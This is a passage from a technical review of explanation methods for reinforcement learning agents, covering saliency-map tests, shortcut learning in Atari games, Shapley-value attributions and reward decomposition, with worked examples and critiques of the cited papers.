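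Atrey and colleagues say that brightness and distance were not correlated even in ordinary play, but in their own figures for the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when near. The impression therefore had some basis, but the relationship almost disappeared when the team moved the enemies. Something else in the game probably varied with distance. This is a better argument for their method than the one they make, since only the intervention could have revealed the mistake.

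They conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools and cannot support an explanation by themselves. The three cases support that conclusion but don't show where each inference went wrong. Huber and colleagues point out that a hypothesis can fail because the map misrepresents the network or because a person misread an accurate map, and that these experiments can't distinguish between the two. The experiments also require a lot of human work for each claim.

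### Scrambling the network

Huber and colleagues' computational tests address only the first possibility, that the map misrepresents the network. Their agents were deep Q-networks, a 2015 design, trained on Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the weight-randomisation test in 2018 for image classifiers. They found that some popular methods gave much the same picture for a trained network as for one with randomised weights, perhaps because the methods were tracing edges in the image.

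Passing the test proves much less, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things, so Huber and colleagues use the test only to find methods that don't work at all. The test can also wrongly flag a method. LIME, one of the methods they tested, divides the screen into patches of similar pixels and gives each patch a single score. By one of three measures of similarity, its maps barely changed when the weights did. That measure compares edges, and the patch edges stay in the same place whatever the network computes, so the result probably doesn't reflect a fault in LIME, which did well on the other two measures.

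### Uncovering the screen

The *insertion* test uncovers a masked screen, starting with the most important pixels. The *deletion* test starts with the complete screen and hides those pixels first, so the output for the chosen action should fall quickly. Huber and colleagues used only insertion because they thought deletion would unfairly favor perturbation methods, which also score pixels by hiding them.

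Their screens have 84 × 84 pixels, and each step uncovers 84 of them. The area under the resulting curve is the map's score. They measured the Q-value of the action, divided by its value on the complete screen, and separately its advantage, which they estimated as

A(I, a) = q(I, a) − (1/|𝒜|) Σ q(I, a′)

where I is the screen, |𝒜| is the number of actions and the sum runs over all of them. The Q-value mainly reflects the agent's forecast, and the advantage its choice.

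The comparison included SARFA and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Occlusion covers one small square at a time and records the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. RISE hides many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results. LIME hides combinations of patches and fits a simple formula to the agent's responses. This table gives the best method for each output and each kind of mask (black or noise), with its score followed by a random map's score in brackets.

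| Output and cover | Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | LIME 1.11 (0.56) |
| Advantage, black | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) |
| Q-value, noise | Occlusion 2.98 (0.85) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | Occlusion 3.54 (0.88) | Occlusion 0.07 (−1.10) |
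| Advantage, noise | SARFA 1.12 (−0.22) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) | SARFA 0.73 (0.40) | Occlusion 1.04 (0.89) |

Roughly, occlusion is best for the agent's forecast and SARFA for its choice, with Breakout as an exception. The blurring method never ranks first. This ranking is uncertain, partly because occlusion and SARFA led only when their own perturbations suited the test's mask, with black patches for a black mask and grey patches for a noise mask. In the first round of tests with noise, before the team tried perturbations better suited to it, random maps beat every real method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The final margin over a random map in Space Invaders, 1.04 against 0.89, probably means little, since the scores for single states had standard deviations of 3.5 and 4.2. The team had also chosen each method's settings by their scores on the insertion test itself, after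 trying 4,918 combinations.

The inputs are a deeper problem, because the network never saw a half-covered Pac-Man screen in training and so was not trained to value one sensibly. Huber and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely hidden screen than to the real one. A curve that stayed at the complete screen's Q-value should score about 1, but occlusion scored 5.65 in Frostbite. Many partly covered screens must therefore have received much higher estimates than the complete ones, and a map can score well by producing such screens.

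Huber and colleagues suggest that more general tests are needed and that, until they exist, users should decide whether to analyse the agent's forecast or its choice. Even a perfect insertion test would show only that certain pixels influence a number the agent computes for a particular screen. It would not show how the agent uses those pixels, which matters most when the agent relies on a shortcut.

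### The opponent's paddle

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with success in training but isn't what the designers meant the agent to use. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the end.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an agent can score well without watching the ball. They found this without a saliency map, by building an agent whose decisions people can read. Software turns the screen into a list of objects with their positions, and fixed formulas compute relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations. The researchers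 then convert the network's policy into a decision tree, so that people can follow its branches from a given screen to the action.

In Pong, the branches relied mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This is because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6% over 100,000 frames. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable indicator of the ball's position.

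The team then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. Their readable agents dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary image-based agents trained with PPO. The scores of deep Q-networks also collapsed. In the normal game, the PPO agents had averaged 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random moves.

Importance maps of the image-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem to be just what a competent player would need. Delfosse and colleagues argue that the result calls the faithfulness of such maps into question. This is only partly fair, because the maps included the opponent's paddle and the agents did depend on it. Highlighting the ball would be unfaithful if the ball made no difference to the action, but hiding the opponent doesn't test that. The viewers' mistake was to assume that the ball was highlighted because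 the agent has to hit it, and the opponent because the agent has to get the ball past it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, make much the same diagnosis. They say the maps mislead viewers into thinking that the agent attends to everything relevant, when it is using one paddle to estimate the height of the ball.

Greydanus and colleagues had come close in 2017, when their Pong maps suggested to them that the agent had "overfit to the particular opponent". Atrey and colleagues list this among the claims that nobody had tested. Greydanus and colleagues had a different mechanism in mind, a precise series of actions that reliably scored a point, but hiding or changing the opponent would have been a good experiment then too.

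An invisible opponent is a new kind of input, so the collapse might come from the unfamiliar screen. A second version of the game is more convincing because it leaves the opponent's paddle visible but holds it still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Every object looks normal, and only the link between paddle and ball is gone. Blüml and colleagues report that agents also play worse in this version.

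### Failing at easier games

Blüml and colleagues extended the idea to a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games, made by overwriting values in the game's memory. Many of the changes make the game easier. For example, in one variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. They deliberately chose easier games because an agent's failure at a harder one could be due to the added difficulty.

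They tested agents trained with algorithms from between 2015 and 2025, each for 200 million frames, on 17 of the games. All the algorithms lost performance on the variations as a whole. IMPALA, from 2018, did best among the image-based agents and still scored above human level on average, but on 15 games chosen for a comparison with people it lost more than half its performance in 10. The people had 10 to 15 minutes to practise and then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, slightly fell on one and clearly fell on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze. (The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.)

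The researchers conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts and choose "the right actions for the wrong reasons". The drop in performance is good evidence that the agents depended on something the variation removed, but it doesn't show what that was, and some of it may not have been a shortcut. An agent that has learned to time its crossing between moving cars, as the designers wanted, could still fail when the cars are parked. People also have a lifetime of experience with streets, and some of their gain could come from practice because they always played the variation last.

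Colour changes hardly affected agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels, but most of them still did badly when the rules of movement changed. Unfamiliar pixels therefore can't be the whole explanation. All of these agents learned one game from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about larger systems trained on many tasks.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed their readable agent's shortcut by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The agent then played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Another approach is to train a network until its saliency maps look right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* on image classifiers, where they could plant shortcuts of known strength. The classifiers had to recognise a piece of clothing, and in most training pictures a coloured square in the corner, the background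 or an overall tint revealed the answer.

Penalising the network for highlights outside the clothing, or rewarding highlights that matched the clothing's outline, raised the maps' average agreement with the outlines by up to 14 percentage points but average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with everything but the clothing masked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with the largest gains where a mask could cleanly remove the shortcut. These results come from classifiers, but the same risk applies to agents. Training a Pong agent until its map highlights only the ball may improve the map without changing what the agent has learned.

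### Maps as a source of hypotheses

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the strongest recent defence of saliency maps. It accepts most of this criticism and adds the missing experiments, using a procedure designed partly in answer to Atrey and colleagues. The researchers label the objects on 50 fixed screens and add up the saliency that falls on each object, repeating this throughout training. "Attention" here means only an object's share of the total saliency. Because the screens never change, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights, not from an object's size or colour. The researchers then compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the main results with other kinds of saliency map, and check whether the differences show up in behaviour.

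Ten agents were trained to play Breakout with each of four algorithms. Early on, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores rose noticeably. By the end, agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while those trained with A2C and PPO had about 20%. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of around 400, so the score alone would not have revealed the difference.

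The profile suggests a prediction: changing the colour of the bricks should hurt the first two kinds of agent more. The researchers measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (r_altered − r_original) / r_original

which is −1 if the agent loses everything and 0 if nothing changes. For DQN and QR-DQN it approached −1 during training, and for A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. This control answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs better than most tests do, since every agent faced the same strange colours and only those with a high share of attention on the bricks failed.

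One possible cause is that DQN and QR-DQN store past experiences in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so rare arrangements of bricks can have a large influence. With bigger buffers, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

A version of Pong with a second ball that earned no points gave a similar result. The maps showed that the agents kept some attention on this ball. When a test forced them to choose between the balls, they mostly went for the one that earned points but sometimes played the other. In this case, the agents' behaviour confirmed the unintended habit that the maps had shown.

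These are better uses of saliency than most of the 46 claims, because each addresses a narrow question, whether one agent depends on an object more than another agent does. The method is less useful when the answer lies in a relation between objects. The researchers acknowledge that their labels can obscure distances and speeds, and the shortcut in Pong is such a relation. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle moves to the height of the main ball, so the same shortcut is available. The profile shows the share of attention that goes to the opponent's paddle, but that share would look the same whether the agent used the paddle to find the ball or to plan a shot past the opponent.

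## Do Shapley values explain the agent's action, its success or its forecast?

If the cleaning robot turns left when it sees either of two wet-floor signs, hiding one feature at a time gives both signs a score of zero. Shapley values avoid this by hiding features in every possible combination. Suppose both signs are up on half of all days and down on the others. Someone who can see neither sign should expect a left turn with probability 0.5. Seeing one sign up raises that probability to 1, and seeing the other then adds nothing. Shapley values split the increase of 0.5 equally, so each sign gets 0.25.

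### Dividing up a vote

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 to divide a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members, where parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A *characteristic function*, v, gives the result each group of players achieves without the others. Here v is 1 if the group has a majority and 0 if it doesn't. No party has a majority alone, but any two do.

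Now let the parties join a coalition one at a time, in random order. Whichever party joins second creates the majority, and each party is second in two of the six possible orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, despite C's 2 seats. In general, a player's value is its average contribution over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every group C that does not include player i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of C come before i.

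Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency:* the shares add up to the difference between the result with all players and the result with none.
- *Linearity:* in a weighted sum of two games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two.
- *Symmetry:* two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- *Nullity:* a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

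Beechey and colleagues write that nullity follows from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but this is a mistake. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three properties, yet it would give a quarter of the credit to a fourth party with no seats.

### What does it mean to hide a feature?

When the method explains an agent, the players are the features of the state, and v(C) is some output of the agent when only the features in C are visible. But a trained network needs a complete input, so someone has to decide how to fill in the hidden values.

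*Independent* removal draws the hidden features' values from other states the agent visits, regardless of the visible features. *Conditional* removal draws them only from states that match the visible features. The self-driving car that follows road signs passes two signs on its route, one with a right arrow and "10 miles" and one with a left arrow and "2 miles". If we hide the distance on the 10-mile sign, an independent draw pairs the right arrow with 2 miles half the time, although no such sign exists. A conditional draw always gives 10 miles.

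Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal because they think an agent's response to an impossible state cannot be interpreted. Their characteristic function for behaviour is

π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

where π(a | s′) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s′. The weight p(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent is in s′, out of all its visits to states that share the visible features s_C. An agent with hidden features therefore acts on a blend of what the real agent does in all the states it can no longer tell apart. Nobody retrains it. Among all policies that use only the visible features, this blend has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy.

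The choice of removal method changes the explanation. At the 10-mile sign the car turns right, and with nothing visible the probability of a right turn is 0.5. Under conditional removal, seeing either the arrow or the distance is enough to raise that probability to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25. Under independent removal, seeing the distance adds nothing, so the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. Only the independent version reflects that the car ignores the distance.

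### North is always best

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) applies the formula to several outputs of the same agent. Its main example is a grid two squares wide and three high, with a goal in each of the top squares. The agent starts in the bottom row, loses a point for every move and gains ten on reaching a goal. There is no discounting, so the return is 8 from the bottom row (states 1 and 2) and 9 from the middle row (states 3 and 4). North is the best action in all four states, and the agent spends equal time in each.

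The features are the coordinates x and y. State 1 is the bottom left square, where both are 1. The table shows what happens there when some features are hidden.

| Visible features | States that match | Average estimate for going north | Action taken | Actual return from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 | North | 8 |
| x | 1, 3 | 8.5 | North | 8 |
| y | 1, 2 | 8 | North | 8 |
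| x and y | 1 | 8 | North | 8 |

To explain the estimate, we average each coordinate's contribution over the two possible orders:

φ_y = ½ (8 − 8.5) + ½ (8 − 8.5) = −0.5

φ_x = ½ (8.5 − 8.5) + ½ (8 − 8) = 0

We use the last column to explain the actual return. Its values don't change, so both coordinates get a Shapley value of 0. They also get 0 for the action.

The −0.5 correctly explains why the estimate is below average, because the bottom row is farther from the goal. But a user who took it as a measure of performance would conclude that knowing its row makes the agent do worse, when it makes no difference.

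For performance, which the 2025 paper calls the outcome, the characteristic function is

v(C) = the expected return from s if the agent follows π_C whenever it is in s, and π in every other state

Since the agent sees every feature in the other states, any change in the return comes from its behaviour in s. The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides the features in every state.

The opposite mistake is possible in noughts and crosses. The agent plays crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw. A draw is worth 0, so the value function is 0 in every position the agent reaches. In the position Beechey and colleagues show, the agent must mark the bottom-centre square or lose, but all nine squares get zero credit for the value function's forecast. When the Shapley values explain performance instead, the two squares with the opponent's noughts get the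 most credit, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

However, these zeros depend on the choice of value function. An agent that acts on Q-values compares 0 for the blocking move with −1 for any other, and that gap does depend on the two noughts. Neither paper explains such gaps, although they bear more directly on the agent's choice than the value of the position does.

A road sign can determine which way the car turns without affecting its success. The 2025 paper quantifies this for the 10-mile and 2-mile signs, using a car that loses one point per move and gains ten at its destination.

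| Sign | Turn taken | Return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

(Under conditional removal, the arrow and the distance get the same score, so each number applies to both.)

Guessing would do no harm at the 10-mile sign, but at the 2-mile sign a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip with −1. A car that guessed there would average 4 instead of 9, and Shapley values divide that difference between the arrow and the distance.

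A feature can even get negative credit for performance. In another small grid from the 2025 paper, the best action is east in state 1 and north everywhere else. State 2 shares a row with state 1, so an agent in state 2 that sees only its row goes east a third of the time, each time losing a point and staying where it is. Its expected return is 6.5, compared with 6.83 when it sees nothing and 7 when it sees both coordinates. The row's Shapley value is −0.17 and the column's is 0.33. The real agent always sees both coordinates and never makes this mistake, so these values describe how an imaginary agent with some coordinates hidden would perform.

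### Clues, mines and dice

The larger examples show how the three kinds of explanation can disagree. In a small version of Mastermind, Beechey and colleagues have the agent guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets positive credit for the agent's next guess and for its return, because the agent needs it to narrow down the codes. It gets negative credit for the estimated return, because it is bad news compared with learning that no letter was right, which would have left only BB.

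In Minesweeper on a four-by-four board with two hidden mines, one numbered square gets the most credit for both the agent's move and its return. Several squares reveal where one mine is, but only this one lets the agent locate the other. That is hard to spot by watching the agent play. In the next position, the unopened squares that hide the mines get negative credit for the return. The researchers guessed that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They tested this by computing the credit for the probability of opening each square, and that credit was positive.

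In a dice game, the agent can re-roll either die, both or neither, and wins if the total is at least ten when the game stops. When the dice show a 3 and a 6, the Shapley values for the estimated return are −0.22 for the 3 and +0.23 for the 6. Across all 36 rolls, a die's Shapley value is negative exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. This qualifies the 2023 paper's statement that explanations of a value function "have no relation" to performance or behaviour. In some games these explanations match the agent's choices, although they don't measure performance or behaviour.

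Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores always average to zero over all the states an agent visits, because each score measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour. This average therefore cannot show how important the feature is overall.

Readers who find a Shapley chart reasonable have only weak evidence that it is right. In the 2023 paper, the researchers explained a taxi agent on its way to a passenger and reported that its y coordinate contributed much more to performance than its x coordinate. They reasoned that seeing y keeps the taxi from trying to pick up the passenger in the wrong place, which carries a ten-point penalty. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped x and y. They say that the earlier discussion was "not entirely incorrect" but considered only some of the feature combinations that the formula averages. Even so, the people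 who invented the method had found a convincing explanation for mislabelled numbers.

### The cost of every combination

A set of n features has 2ⁿ combinations, and each requires an average over the states. The Minesweeper board has about 175,000 states and 16 features, which have 65,536 combinations. Beechey and colleagues describe this as close to the limit for exact calculation.

Their 2025 paper outlines, but does not test, a method based on random sampling that needs less computation. To estimate feature i's credit for an action, we put the features in a random order and let C be those that come before i. We then draw one state that matches the actual state on C and i, and another that matches it on C alone. The action's probability in the first state minus its probability in the second is one sample, and the average of many samples approaches the Shapley value. To estimate credit for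 the return, we also have to run the agent in the environment and measure how well it does. The method requires the distribution of states that match each set of visible features, and in a large environment that distribution has to be learned too.

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate Shapley values. One network receives a state with some features masked and is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities. Many states look alike once features are masked, so the best possible prediction is the average of the action probabilities across those states, which is exactly the characteristic function. A second network learns to output the Shapley values directly, so explaining a new state takes a single pass. Explanations of the return need another network, which estimates how well the agent would do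 with any set of features hidden in any one state. Without it, each combination of state and hidden features would be a separate learning problem.

On a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available, each network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. An error of that size would allow typical mistakes of about 0.1, which is large relative to the scores of 0.25 for the car's turn. Errors also accumulated when one network learned from another's approximations. A variant that replaces the first network with a single randomly drawn state per update avoided this problem and halved the training time.

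The largest test had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about 1.2 million updates for the masked-input network and 0.7 million for the Shapley network, nearly the same as for 24 features. But nobody can compute the exact Shapley values at that scale, and Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low training loss shows only that the Shapley network has learned to explain the masked-input network's approximations. They present one board where the scores look logical, giving no credit to a redundant early guess or to unused rows, but this again tests only plausibility. A standard Atari input is also much larger, with 7,056 pixels.

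### The axioms don't choose the game

The 2025 framework paper describes its attributions as "uniquely determined by the underlying axioms", which is true once the characteristic function v is fixed. The axioms determine how to divide v, but not which output v should measure, how to hide features or what counts as a feature. In the grid, −0.5 and 0 are both correct Shapley values for the y coordinate in state 1, under different choices of v.

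Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare versions of the method for ordinary prediction models and find that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They also show that the axioms apply to v, not to the model. Nullity guarantees zero credit to a feature that adds nothing to v, but under conditional removal a feature that the model does not use can still add something to v. They trained a simple model to predict the progress of diabetes, and conditional removal gave credit to the seven of its ten inputs that the model did not use.

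In an extreme case, every feature value occurs in only one state. Any single feature then identifies the state, so all the features get equal credit whatever the model does with them. This happened to the car, because each arrow and each distance appears on only one sign. It could also happen to a robot arm that measures its joint angles so precisely that it rarely records the same angle twice. Treating similar values as equal helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then depend on how similar values must be to count as equal. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that continuous states are a key challenge and suggest learning a model of the distribution.

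In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a causal argument for independent removal. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To measure the effect of some inputs, we should therefore set them by hand and draw the others from their usual distribution, independently of the values we set. Their example is a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, which always equals the first. When both are 1, conditional removal gives the unused input a Shapley value of 0.25, the same as it gave the distance on the car's sign.

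Beechey and colleagues reply that a neural network usually makes some use of every input, so a truly unused feature is rare outside contrived examples. They add that their framework works with either kind of removal, as long as users understand the assumptions. The first point is not very convincing, because users want to know how much a network relies on a feature, not only whether it relies on it at all. In Pong, agents use the opponent's paddle to find the ball, and the heights of the paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated. Conditional removal would give the two nearly equal credit whichever one the agent followed, so it could not reveal the shortcut.

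Their objection to impossible states is stronger. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between conditional and independent removal a "catch-22". Conditional removal requires a separate model of how the features are related, and independent removal depends on how the network handles inputs unlike any it has seen. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but not on the unrealistic combinations that a popular Shapley package generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third kind of removal, which accounts for how setting one feature would affect the others, but this requires knowing how the features causally affect one another. In Pong, it is simpler to break the correlation by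 holding the opponent's paddle still within the game.

Shapley values also depend on the choice of features. Suppose an agent brakes only when sensors A and B are both on, and each is on half the time, independently of the other. When both are on, each gets a Shapley value of 0.375 for the decision to brake. Now add sensor C, an exact copy of B. By the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for conditional removal, A's value rises to 0.417, and B and C get 0.167 each. A's value is now two and a half times B's, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

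The units of the output can also change how features are ranked. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds (another scale for the same probability) and its final yes-or-no decision can differ in which feature they rank highest, and even in whether a feature's contribution is positive or negative. An agent's designer faces a similar choice between explaining action probabilities and explaining the raw scores behind them.

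Another objection is that Shapley values can conflict with a logical definition of relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. It shows that exact Shapley values can credit irrelevant features and give no credit to relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

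For example, imagine a car that stops if the light is red or the crossing is blocked, each of which is true half the time, independently. Today the light is red and the crossing is clear. The red light guarantees the stop, so the clear crossing is logically irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −1/8 because a clear crossing on its own makes a stop less likely. That value is a reasonable measure of evidence, but it is misleading if read as part of what made the car stop. The proofs therefore rule out the common reading of the chart as showing what caused the action, but they don't show that the formula is wrong.

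Beechey and colleagues largely agree with their critics about how to read Shapley values. They say that the values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and that users have to test any hypothesis they draw from them, as in the Minesweeper example. They also mention other ways of dividing credit, such as Banzhaf values, which rest on different axioms, so their claim is more modest than "uniquely determined" suggests.

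Kumar and colleagues point out that a Shapley explanation has an unstated foil, the average output. In the grid, the scores for the estimate explain why it is 8 rather than 8.5, but no state has an estimate of 8.5, and a user is unlikely to have expected one. Sundararajan and Najmi's preferred version replaces the average with the output for a specific input, the *baseline*, and fills in hidden features with their values from that input. Someone who wants to know why the cleaning robot turned left today but right yesterday can use yesterday's state as the baseline. If only the sign has changed, it gets all the credit. If several features have changed, the method has to mix today's values with yesterday's, and some of the mixtures may again be states that could never occur.

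## How does reward decomposition explain a preference, and when are its bars wrong?

Reward decomposition divides an agent's output among the kinds of reward the agent expects, whereas saliency maps and Shapley values divide it among the parts of the input. For example, the cleaning robot's Q-value of 3 for going right combines the points it would lose by moving, the points it would lose in the puddle and the ten points it would gain at the dock. If the designers track these rewards separately during training, anyone can later see how much each contributes to a decision.

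The approach is fairly rare. Saulières counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcomes, fewer than for any other way of explaining an action in the survey. Only 10 of the 31 use rewards. But *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for radio engineers, still presents the two forms of explanation that researchers at Oregon State University developed in 2018 and 2019.

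### One Q-value for each kind of reward

The standard version comes from Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The designers name a set of reward types, and the environment returns a separate number for each type at every step. The agent still tries to maximise the total. For each type c it learns a Q-value, Q_c(s, a), which is the return of that type alone if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Since all the types share one policy, their Q-values add up to the ordinary one:

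Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

On the robot's starting tile, with the sign up and no discounting, the decomposed values are:

| Reward type | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Water | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Dock | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The last column is a *reward difference explanation*, or RDX. For a chosen action a₁ and a foil a₂, it consists of the differences

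Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Researchers usually draw the explanation as a bar chart, with reasons for the chosen action above the line and reasons against it below. Going left takes the robot two extra moves but avoids four points of water damage. The dock has the largest values in the table but no bar, because the robot expects to reach it either way.

A large expected reward can therefore have no effect on a decision. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this point into a measure for agents whose actions vary continuously, such as how hard to fire an engine. They remove one reward type from the total and see how far the best action moves:

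influence of c = ‖ argmaxₐ Q(s, a) − argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) − Q_c(s, a)] ‖

For the robot, this test singles out the water penalty. Without it, right would be worth 7 and left 5, so the robot would turn right. If only the movement penalty or only the dock reward were removed, the robot would still turn left.

The agents in that study have a separate network that picks the action, and the Q-values only train it, so their bars are one step further from the decision than the robot's. Decomposition also made learning harder. The simplest decomposed version of the algorithm did worse than the ordinary one across eight control tasks, and needed two changes to the training procedure to match it.

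An RDX, like the Q-values it is computed from, compares single steps and not whole plans. For the bystander who asked why the robot did not take the route through the puddle, the chart would attribute the whole difference to the moves and show no bar for water. That is correct for a single step to the right, but the bystander would wrongly conclude that water did not affect the choice of route.

### The fewest reasons that settle it

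Three bars are easy to read, but OpenAI trained agents for the video game Dota 2 with more than ten types of reward. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, therefore proposed showing only the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Juozapaitis and colleagues added the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary, and called the pair a *minimal sufficient explanation*, or MSX.

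Suppose an RDX has the differences +5, +3, +1, −4 and −2. They sum to +3, so the agent prefers the first action. The MSX takes four steps:

1. Add up the disadvantages: 4 + 2 = 6.
2. Take the advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds 6. The first, 5, is too small, but 5 + 3 = 8 is enough. The positive set is {5, 3}.
3. Leave out the smallest member of that set. What remains, 5, is the *just-insufficient advantage*.
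4. Take the disadvantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds 5. The first, 4, is too small, but 4 + 2 = 6 is enough. The negative set is {4, 2}.

The positive set shows that the preference would hold without the +1. The negative set shows why the +3 is needed, since the two disadvantages together outweigh the +5 alone. Here the MSX drops only one of the five bars. If the chosen action is at least as good on every reward type, both sets are empty, so the MSX gives no explanation for the clearest preferences.

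Erwig and colleagues tried the idea on a grid where an agent collects fruit and lightning can end the game. They used nine reward types, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. In one state, the agent preferred right to up even though four reward types favored up by a combined 0.20. The three largest advantages of going right added up to 0.22, enough to outweigh them. When right was compared with left, an advantage of 0.14 from a single fruit outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Under the best policy, one reward type was enough to outweigh the disadvantages for the vast majority of action pairs.

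That count depends on how the designers divide the reward. If they split the +5 in the worked example into two types worth 2.5 each, the positive set becomes {3, 2.5, 2.5}, and the +3 moves from second place to first. If they merge the +5 with the −4, the chart shows a single advantage of 1 and hides the biggest trade-off in the decision. Neither change affects the agent's total Q-values, so its choices stay the same. An MSX selects the main reasons from the designers' reward types, which may be poorly chosen.

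### Which action comes next?

To be useful, the bars have to be right, and that depends on a detail of training. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r_c and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the estimate assumes will come next. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that differ only in this assumption:

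- *HRA*, short for Hybrid Reward Architecture, lets each reward type assume its own favourite next action, the one with the highest Q_c.
- *drSARSA* uses the action the agent really takes next during training, including random moves made to explore.
- *drQ*, decomposed reward Q-learning, uses the action with the highest total, which is the one the finished agent would take.

In an invented example, an agent has three possible moves. One ends the game with a treasure worth 15, another ends it with gold worth 10, and the third leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.99. For drSARSA, the agent picks one of the three moves at random a tenth of the time.

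| Move | HRA: treasure + gold | drSARSA: treasure + gold | drQ: treasure + gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the treasure | 15 + 0 = 15 | 15 + 0 = 15 | 15 + 0 = 15 |
| Take the gold | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Stay put | 14.85 + 9.90 = 24.75 | 14.33 + 0.34 = 14.67 | 14.85 + 0 = 14.85 |

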